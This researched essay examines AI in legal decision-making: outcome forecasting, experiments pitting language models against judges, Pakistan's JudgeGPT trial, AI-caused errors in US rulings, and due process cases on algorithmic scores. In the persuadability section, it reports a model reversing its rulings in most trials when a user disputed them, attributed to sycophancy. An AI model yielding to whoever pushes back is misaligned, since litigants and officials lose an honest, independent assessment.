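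In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 judgments on freedom of expression that the European Court of Human Rights had published since April 2025, and reported results for 22 of them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts and had it predict whether the Court had found a violation, under three sets of instructions. The model was 82 percent accurate with one set and 77 percent accurate with the other two. The Court had found a violation in 77 percent of these cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched the two lower results and got one fewer case right than the best.

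GPT-5.4 barely beat giving the same answer for every case, even though it had advantages that a real forecaster lacks. The facts came from finished judgments, and about half the cases could have been in its training data, which ran to the end of August 2025. The study found no evidence of forecasting skill, but 22 cases are too few to rule out a modest amount.

A few recent tests use cases that were undecided or too new for the models to have learned. In Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025), *The Economist* set language models against the public in forecasting pending cases from the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of that term. All four models came out before the term opened, so the rulings could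 hardly have been in their training data.

Stillwell and Harrington found the models surprisingly accurate in some respects, but concluded that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices came from the justices' normal ideological positions. The models also predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds. The term was also easy to forecast, since almost every case came out as most observers had expected (Nielson 2026, *An Unsurprising Term from an Unsurprising Court*).

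### Ordinary lawsuits and the cases that settle

Most disputes never reach a judgment, so a model trained only on judgments has no data on them. Suppose 100 people sue, 60 of them settle for a reasonable sum, and 10 of the other 40 win in court. Claimants win a quarter of the cases in the model's training data, although 70 of the 100 settled or won. The 77 percent rate of violations at the European Court of Human Rights has the same problem. The court rejects most applications without ruling on the merits, so the odds for somebody deciding whether to apply are much lower than 77 percent.

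Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, avoided both leakage and this gap. For 102,721 civil cases from U.S. state and federal courts, they made a new forecast at each filing, using only what was on record by then. They forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The test cases were all later than the training cases.

The model predicted the outcome correctly for 61 percent of filings. Always predicting settlement would have been right for 45 percent. A simpler version, which used little more than the court, the area of law, the kinds of parties and the stage of the case, reached 58 percent. The full text, comparisons with similar earlier cases and the records of the judges and law firms therefore added only three percentage points.

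Accuracy varied widely between cases. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but only about one filing in twenty received a probability that high. Injury and other tort claims were the easiest to predict, and business, property and intellectual-property disputes were the hardest. Among cases of the same length, forecasts did not improve as evidence accumulated, and the hard cases were hard to predict from the first filing.

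Some of the outcome labels are wrong. Parties who settle may ask the court to dismiss the case, and Lera and colleagues had to count these dismissals as losses for the plaintiff unless the record mentioned a settlement. A legal aid office that used a model trained on these labels could turn away people whose claims were likely to bring them money.

### How forecasts affect a dispute before any ruling

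Forecasts matter most for settlement. In the standard economic account, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed in 1984, a claimant accepts any offer above the expected award minus the cost of going to trial. A defendant will pay up to the expected award plus their own costs. If J is the award, p₁ and p₂ are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs, a settlement is possible when

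(p₁ − p₂) × J ≤ c₁ + c₂

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The claimant thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning and wants at least $55,000. The defendant thinks her chance is 30 percent and will pay at most $45,000, so they go to trial. If both trusted a forecast of 50 percent, they would both prefer any settlement between $35,000 and $65,000 to a trial. Lera and colleagues expect shared forecasts to produce earlier and cheaper settlements in this way, though they note that forecasts help least in the uncertain disputes where people most need help.

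Settlement works differently when only one side has the forecast. Suppose an insurer's software correctly gives an injured man a 60 percent chance of winning, while he has no lawyer and guesses 30 percent. He would take anything above $15,000, so the insurer can offer $20,000 for a claim with an expected award of $60,000. Insurers, debt collectors and government agencies handle thousands of similar cases and can afford the tools and data, while most individuals go to court once or twice in their lives. Lera and colleagues raise this concern and suggest giving both sides access to the forecasts. That would help, but people would still need some legal knowledge to use them well.

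Litigation funders, who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the award, also rely on forecasts. A funder who spends $200,000 for 30 percent of a possible $2 million award breaks even on average if the claim has a one-in-three chance of success. Better forecasts could make funding cheaper for strong claims, but no funder will back a claim with a 25 percent chance on these terms, however badly the claimant was treated.

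Some of those unlikely claims are important for the law. A model trained on past rulings rates a challenge to an old precedent as weak because earlier challenges failed. Stiglitz worries that if such cases settle or never begin, courts will lose opportunities to revise outdated rules. Forecasts can also help cause the losses they predict. Pell goes to her hearing alone because the tool rated her chances low, and she loses partly because she is alone. Her loss then becomes training data for the next version of the tool.

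Forecasts can also influence where people sue, if the odds differ between courts or judges. Patent owners have sought out a favorable judge without software. By 2021 nearly a quarter of new U.S. patent suits were going to Alan Albright, a judge in Waco, Texas, whose procedures patent owners liked. The following year his district began randomly assigning new patent cases filed in Waco among a dozen judges.

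### France's ban on profiling judges

France's 2019 ban on using judges' identities to analyse or predict their behaviour is partly a response to this kind of tactic. The ban also covers court clerks and prohibits comparing judges with one another. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Companies may still sell forecasts based on the facts of a case or the type of claim.

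France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on profiling judges before it took effect. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage people to choose their court strategically. Another argument for the ban is that chance alone could make two identical judges look very different in a published ranking. A judge who allows half of all appeals in the long run will usually allow anywhere from 6 to 14 of the next 20. French panels also issue a single judgment without dissents, so a judge's name on it doesn't reveal how that judge voted.

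One argument against the ban is that due process requires an impartial decider, and partiality is hard to show without comparing judges. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty used machine learning to analyse French deportation appeals and published results showing that individual presiding judges rejected them at very different rates. Some of this variation may have come from the mix of cases, but outsiders can only check by doing more of the kind of analysis the law now restricts. Experienced local lawyers already know which judges are strict, and the ban leaves them with that advantage over newcomers and people without a lawyer.

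How much accuracy forecasters lose under the ban depends on the court. Lera and colleagues found that information about judges and law firms added little once their model had the record and similar earlier cases. Information about judges matters more at the U.S. Supreme Court. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues had models predict the answers of two justices in each case, the one who wrote the majority opinion and the one who wrote the dissent. Because the two justices disagreed, a model without information about them gives the same answer for both and scores exactly 50 percent. Profiles of the justices' legal philosophy, which the models compiled from past opinions, raised this to about 62 percent even though the names were hidden.

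Stiglitz points out that courts have other ways to limit profiling because they control much of the data. They could, he suggests, wait longer to announce which judges will hear a case, or publish unsigned opinions. The Court of Justice of the European Union already publishes no dissents. Assigning judges at random after a case has begun would remove most of the benefit of shopping for a judge, and researchers could still study judges' decisions. It would not stop someone from publishing a list of "lenient" judges to intimidate them, and that risk is a better argument for a criminal law than judge shopping is. A ban on that conduct, with an exemption for research and journalism, would protect judges while restricting public scrutiny less than France's ban does.

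## Can a language model do a judge's work?

A judge, unlike a forecaster, has to establish the facts, apply the law to them and answer the losing side's arguments. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work, nearly always with the facts already settled and written up. The better models apply a clear legal rule more consistently than federal judges, but in hard cases the models' decisions can depend on who wrote the arguments. Judges already use such models as assistants. The best evidence on that practice concerns how many cases the judges close, which is easier to measure than whether they decide them correctly.

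### Precedent and sympathy

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which U.S. federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The file came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Only the precedent should have mattered, but it had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the defendant's character had a large effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

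In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran also reworded the instructions to try to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but this did not work.

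Their later test used GPT-5 and a car-accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The accident had links to more than one state, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago's account of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner. The AI models made no mistakes. Some versions of the case used a fixed rule, and others used a looser standard that leaves the judge some discretion. Counting every departure from the expected answer as an error is fair under the rule, but less fair under the standard.

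Other companies' models show this rigidity too. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the legal rules when told to do justice. Lay people and legal professionals balanced the two.

### Why Posner doubts the formalist judge

Posner is unconvinced that ignoring a defendant's charm amounts to the impartiality that due process requires, because the students behaved the same way. In the lecture he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that people follow rules strictly before they have much experience of judging, and that experienced judges may depart from a rule for good reasons as well as bad ones.

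Joan Pell's dispute shows how both could be true. The rule on her allowance counts what she earned in the same week, and she earned nothing, so a strict rule-follower would cancel the $2,600 debt. But suppose she had filed her appeal a day late because she was in hospital, and the statute excused lateness for "good cause". That phrase doesn't settle whether a hospital stay is enough, or whether she should have asked a relative to post the form. Strictness helps claimants when an agency hasn't followed a clear rule, but it is much less useful when the legislature has deliberately left a question open.

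Posner also argues that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and not from the motives and pressures behind the decisions. A model can write plausible reasons, but nobody can be sure that those reasons produced its answer. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the judges in the war-crimes experiment also gave reasons that left out what had apparently influenced them. His stronger objection is that a model deciding one file at a time does not work within a hierarchy of courts or respond to other judges and the public, as a judge does.

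Whether the model or the judge did better therefore depends on what a judge is for, a question that Posner and Saran say has stumped scholars for centuries. In close cases, Posner prefers a human judge for a reason unrelated to accuracy, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that models should support judges rather than reproduce everything they do.

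Consistency is probably the strongest point in the models' favour, because two people with the same case should get the same result. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Consistent sentences can still be wrong, however, and the paper measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence for lack of a better standard.

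The consistency may also disappear once courts use different models. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side would receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. The models were advising a party rather than ruling on a case, but if they disagreed this much in their rulings, a court's choice of model would settle a disputed question of law without any judge or legislature having considered it.

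### How easily an advocate can sway a model

A judge must be open to persuasion, or the hearing is pointless, but must not always side with the better speaker. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, April 2026) measured where models fall between these extremes.

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals that had split the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Judge models then received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates. The researchers tested 20 set-ups as judges, from large commercial models to small free ones, often running the same model with more and with less reasoning.

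Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side. If the quality of the argument made no difference, any advocate would therefore win about half of its cases. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from an even split:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases the two advocates won, and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25.

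The advocates' skill affected the outcome in all 20 set-ups. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge model. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63 and 90 percent of the time, and between 66 and 79 percent when the judge was a large commercial model.

Some of this is legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a legal point that the other missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had advocates argue against copies of themselves, and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though only one of the differences was large enough to rule out chance by itself. Legal content therefore matters somewhat. But the judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, while two law graduates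 who compared pairs of the arguments did not. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so it is hard to say what a correct ranking would be.

Suppose 100 claimants like Pell have appeals that could go either way, and the agency has the better advocate in every case. If GPT-5.1 were the judge and the gap between advocates were as wide as the widest in the experiment, about 30 claimants would win instead of 50. Good lawyers sway human judges too, and Suttle and Lillis didn't include human judges for comparison, so nobody knows whether a model would make Pell's disadvantage worse. But an agency with access to the same model would gain a new advantage, because it could test hundreds of drafts on the model before the hearing and file the one that won most often, which it can't do with a human judge.

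However, all four advocates in the experiment were language models that an ordinary person could use cheaply. Pell might close much of the gap by having one draft her argument, if she knew which facts to give it.

#### The order of the arguments

Which side goes first has no bearing on the merits, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order, the winner changed in 11 percent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17 percent with GPT-5.1, 16 to 18 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58 percent with the smallest version of GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting.

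Not all of those changes come from the order, because models also vary from run to run. Without any arguments, one of the Gemini set-ups gave its usual answer 89 percent of the time. Two of its runs can therefore differ up to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20 percent, of the time, which is more than the 11 percent seen after the swap. Chance could explain all of Gemini's result but can't easily explain Claude's, because the Claude set-up that changed most often after the swap had given its usual answer 97 percent of the time without arguments. The cause hardly matters to a litigant, because either way the result depended on something other than the facts and the law.

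Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to change its answer when a user disputed its decision. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against the side it normally favoured, it changed its answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials, but this rose to 55 to 66 percent when they presented the same kind of argument as a reply to its own earlier decision. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. Giving the model both sides of the argument removes most of the problem, but an official who argues with it about a draft decision presents only one view, and may get the answer he or she wanted.

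### Writing the judgment

Picking the winner is only part of a judge's job. In 2025 Michał Karp and colleagues tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has a multiple-choice test of procurement law and a practical part in which the candidate writes a judgment. The models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Polish model Bielik, were tested with and without access to legal materials.

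The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. They cited the wrong provisions, made things up and argued poorly. Karp and colleagues also had models mark the written answers, and the marks often differed from those of the official examiners.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, and nobody seems to have published their results on the same exam, so the original result is weak evidence of what a model could write today. The persuadability figures are also becoming dated, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but someone would have to rerun the tests to find out.

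### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to run the largest trial of an AI assistant for judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. The assistant, JudgeGPT (unrelated to the article of that name by Ferrari and colleagues), is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

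Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | None |

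Training made a large difference to how judges used the tool. The targeted course had six evening lectures with practical assignments and warned judges about invented citations. Judges who took it used the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

The best-known result is that courts closed 6.3 percent more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimated this by comparing districts, not the three groups of judges, because Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge. They looked at the share of judges in each district who had received the tool and the targeted course in March 2024, which was about 20 percent in the median district. Going from zero to that share corresponded to 1,848 more closed cases a year, against an average of roughly 29,200. The result held up in several checks, including leaving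 out one region at a time.

There is still reason to doubt the figure. If a fifth of the judges raised a whole district's output by 6.3 percent, and they had ordinary caseloads, they must have closed about a third more cases each, on average. Yet the trained judges sent only about five prompts a week. Those prompts may have saved a great deal of drafting, but it seems at least as likely that the true effect is smaller, or that something else helped these districts. The court records cover only one year after the first training and end before the other two groups took their course, so they also can't separate the effect of the software from that of the lectures.

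#### Were the rulings right?

Closing more cases is a gain only if the rulings are no worse, and on that Mehmood and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence.

Appeals did not rise; the number per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1 percent for a typical increase in exposure, and that fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. But people decide whether to appeal based on the cost, their chances and their lawyer's advice. Someone who wrongly loses a case may not have the money to appeal. A polished judgment could also discourage appeals by making a bad decision look sound. The share of rulings that higher courts overturn would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for that data.

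The study also used a GPT model to compare the writing in judgments by the same judge from before and after the training, without labels showing which was which. The model chose the later judgment in about 59 percent of pairs for judges with the targeted training and 42 percent for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers repeated some of the comparisons. Their combined verdict matched the model's choice 70.6 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

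This is decent evidence that the judgments read better. It can't establish that they were correct, because a reader who has only the judgment doesn't know what the witnesses said or which document the judge overlooked. A judgment that stated clearly and in good order that Pell earned $300 a week would score well even if the figure was wrong. A GPT model may also favour text that another GPT model helped to write. The judgments came from the judges' own course submissions, which may not be typical of their work.

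In nearly 60 percent of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked the model to explain law or procedure. In about a fifth, they had already settled the point and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, they asked the model to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. This last group matters most for due process because the losing party is entitled to a decision from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues could not tell how often the judges adopted the model's output.

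### American judges and their errors

Many American judges use AI too, though the share is unclear. In a 2026 survey of 502 federal judges, 112 replied, and over 60 percent of those (about 68) had used AI tools in their work. If none of the 390 who did not reply had used AI, the true share among the 502 would be under 14 percent. If all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while those who use it quietly may have preferred not to. Althouse (2026), a retired law professor, adds in a blog post that the 60 percent includes only judges who admitted using AI, and asks how the question was worded.

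Judges mostly describe modest uses of AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told *The Washington Post* that AI instantly produces a chronology of events that would take his clerks up to an hour. He called it "an extra set of eyes". Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, went further and asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the court decided the case on another point.

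Daniel Ho of Stanford objects in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that a language model is not a lookup engine for American English, because its developers have trained and tuned it to give a certain kind of answer. A judge can check a model's chronology against the case file, but can check its answer about a word's ordinary meaning only against the dictionaries and usage records that the judge might have consulted in the first place.

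Two federal rulings from the summer of 2025 contained mistakes that a non-expert could recognise. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on statements from people who did not appear in the record. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit in an opinion that attributed invented quotations to real cases and misstated the outcomes of others. Lawyers in both cases pointed out the problems, and the judges withdrew the rulings.

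That October, the judges explained what had happened after Senator Charles Grassley asked whether they had used AI. One of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and both have since tightened their procedures.

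A judgment in Quebec has likewise cited cases that do not exist. Invented cases are among the easier errors to catch, because anyone with a legal database can search for them. A false statement about the evidence is harder to catch, since only people who know the file will notice it. In the Mississippi and New Jersey cases, both sides had lawyers who knew the file well. If Pell lost and read the ruling on her own, she would probably assume that the cases it cited were real.

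These incidents can't show how common such errors are, because nobody counts the rulings in which a mistake went unnoticed. Judges and clerks also made mistakes before they had chatbots, but a draft full of errors can now look finished, so a busy judge can no longer tell from its appearance how much work went into it.

### An AI arbitrator

The closest thing to an AI judge in regular American practice is a private arbitration service. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It takes only cases that can be decided on documents, without live witnesses, and only if both sides agree. The association developed it using more than 1,500 past construction awards. The software assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary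 and signs the final version.

Posner thinks AI deciders may first catch on in arbitration because they are expected to be faster and much cheaper, the University of Chicago reports. The limits on the association's version are sensible. Excluding live witnesses avoids the question of whom to believe, which none of the experiments above tested. Construction companies usually have lawyers and can judge whether a cheaper process is worth the risk.

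Their consent is also fairly genuine. Consent would mean much less if a phone company wrote AI arbitration into its standard contract, since few customers read those terms and none can negotiate them. A benefits claimant is in an even weaker position. If the agency offered Pell a quick decision by AI or a year's wait for a hearing, she might choose the AI only because she needed the money.

The parties rely on the human arbitrator to catch errors, but the arbitrator may be tempted to approve a fluent draft without checking it closely. A mistake at that stage is hard to undo because American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary error of law or fact is usually not enough. Wingate and Neals could withdraw their rulings when lawyers complained, and a higher court could have reversed them.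 A construction company that finds the same kind of error in its award may be unable to get it corrected.

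## Which due process rights does automation put at risk?

An appeal can correct an error only if somebody finds it. When software decides a case, the person affected may get a letter, a hearing and written reasons and still be unable to find out what went wrong. American courts have intervened when a program more or less determined the result. They have been more lenient when a judge weighed the program's output along with other evidence, even in prison sentencing.

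### A letter with a number in it

In Idaho, the public health programme Medicaid pays for the home care of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, and a computer program sets each person's yearly budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho explained how it works in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). An assessor fills in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting and copies the answers into the program, which starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman's 2011 budget, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

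In 2011 Idaho sent letters lowering people's budgets. The plaintiffs alleged in their complaint, published by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), that the cuts were as high as 42 percent and that the state treated its method as a secret. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued that calculating a lower budget did not take anyone's property, but a federal appeals court disagreed. The court also found the letters inadequate, because people who didn't know why their budgets had fallen could not prepare a defence.

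The state's third attempt at a letter shows how easily a form can appear to meet this requirement without doing so. It had a single box for the assessor to tick after having "observed or verified" a change in the person's needs. An assessor who relied entirely on someone else's remarks could tick it and add nothing, so the recipient would never learn what those remarks were. Winmill rejected the form and suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a compulsory explanation if the assessor had verified a change without observing it.

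A letter can also fail to mention that software was involved. Joan Pell might then assume that a caseworker had checked her earnings week by week, and she can't ask to see a risk score she has never heard of. This omission is probably more common than it appears from court cases, since people sue only over software they know about.

### A hearing that can't reach the rule

Idaho offered hearings, but the hearing officer could only uphold the decision or send it back, not change a budget or approve a service that the department had refused. Managers could raise a budget in an informal review if a person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and the department gave no reasons when it refused.

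There was good reason to doubt the budgets. The department began building the program with 3,512 people's records but used only 733, because the others had errors or gaps, including one that listed a budget of $24 million. That is a loss of 79 percent, although the court's opinion gives 66 percent. Officials estimated that the program gave too little to between 10 and 15 percent of participants. Under an earlier procedure, staff could reconsider disputed budgets, and they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. This suggests that staff were correcting many mistakes when the state abolished the procedure, though the 62 percent can't be extended to all budgets, because the people who asked for reconsideration probably had the strongest claims.

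Many participants also couldn't manage an appeal alone, and almost 39 percent had no legal guardian. A lawyer asked a programme manager how the department made sure that people with no family, guardian or willing volunteer could appeal. The manager said she wasn't aware that it did anything.

Winmill held that the program was so unreliable that it cut benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would improve the program and test it regularly, how it would define "health and safety", and how it would find a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut. A fourth plan concerned a secret scoring booklet, discussed below.

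Danielle Citron had described the same kind of failure in *Technological Due Process*. Her examples included Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule change and invite comments. A programmer who misreads a statute changes the rule without doing either. A hearing officer who only checks a claimant's figure against the computer record then applies the programmer's version. If the officer at Pell's hearing checked only whether $15,600 divided by 52 is $300, the agency would win.

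Citron wanted systems to record which rules they applied in each case, so that a claimant could find the faulty rule. She also wanted agencies to release their source code and test it, and hearing officers to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's answer. She thought people should keep making the decisions that call for discretion. Carnat argues that language models make the problem worse in courts, because they can do more kinds of work with more autonomy, and outsiders can examine even less of the data behind them. Citron's first remedy is also harder to apply to language models, because there may be no written rule to record.

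### State v. Loomis

The best-known American case on risk scores concerns Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the dismissed shooting charges at sentencing.

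Before sentencing Loomis, the judge received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sells to corrections departments. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence after release, and of a violent offence after release. Loomis scored high on all three. Wisconsin's corrections department had written in the report that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

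The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate, that they described a group when he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS unlawfully took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three claims in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

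#### Secrecy, gender and group data

Northpointe treats how COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Earlier rulings had established that a defendant must be able to see and correct the background report, and Loomis said he couldn't correct a calculation he wasn't allowed to see. The court answered that he and the judge had seen the same scores. He could also check a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, such as the entry showing 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts proved the scores wrong.

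This would help someone whose file contained a false arrest, but not someone whose file was correct and whose score was wrong because the program gave arrests too much weight. Loomis could have pointed to a steady job, for example, but without knowing the program's weights, neither he nor the judge could tell whether the score already reflected it.

Neither the parties nor the court knew for certain how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court did not find out who was right, and held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way. It added that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The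 justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

Loomis's claim about group data is more difficult. If 60 of every 100 people with his answers reoffend, the score can be accurate for the group without showing whether he is one of the 60. The defence's expert compared this to how car insurers group drivers. The corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. It expected its staff to disagree with the program in about 10 percent of cases.

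The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but said a judge could consider the score alongside other information. That seems right if the only objection is that the score generalises from other people, because a judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to reoffend does the same. The objection is much stronger when combined with the secrecy. To show that he was an exception, Loomis needed to know which group the program had compared him with and which facts had put him in it. His expert testified that the judge didn't even know whether the group came from Wisconsin.

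#### Do the warnings protect anyone?

The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing with limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

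- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, and cannot identify a high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
- the comparison group is national, nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
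- the developers designed COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings did not help Loomis, whose judge had never seen them. The court upheld the sentence mainly because the judge later said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that the defense would not have objected to the sentence if nobody had mentioned the scores, which made the case fairly easy for the state.

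The test is hard on other defendants too. A judge who has seen a high score can't really know what sentence he or she would have chosen without it. Serious crimes and long records are common among people facing prison, so the judge can usually cite another reason. A judge who must give independent reasons can therefore find them after the score has determined the sentence, and an appeal court can't tell these from reasons that actually led to the sentence.

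One of the limits is also hard to apply. If the judge decides, partly because of the score, that a man can't live safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison. The score has then influenced whether he goes to prison, even though the court ruled out that use.

The warnings might still make a careful judge more sceptical, and a defence lawyer can quote them. But they don't specify how far a judge should adjust a score, or in which direction. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. Abrahamson wanted to go further than the warnings by having judges discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to review.

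### When challengers won access

A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a SAS Institute program that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much a teacher contributed. Courthouse News reported that soon after adopting it in 2012, the district set a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS refused to disclose its algorithm to the teachers or, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, to the district. The district therefore could not check the scores it was using to end teachers' careers.

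In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go ahead. The school district argued that it had given teachers general explanations and that the score was only one factor. But a data-entry mistake or a bug could make a score wrong, and no teacher had enough information to find the error. The school district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which might change the other scores.

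Smith observed that a court could protect the teachers and leave the trade secret intact by striking down the policy of firing people on the basis of secret scores. SAS could keep its algorithm private, but a public employer could not then use it to dismiss someone. This is a good answer to the worry that due process would force companies to publish their algorithms.

The district settled later in 2017, before a final judgment. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel to advise on how it evaluates teachers, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

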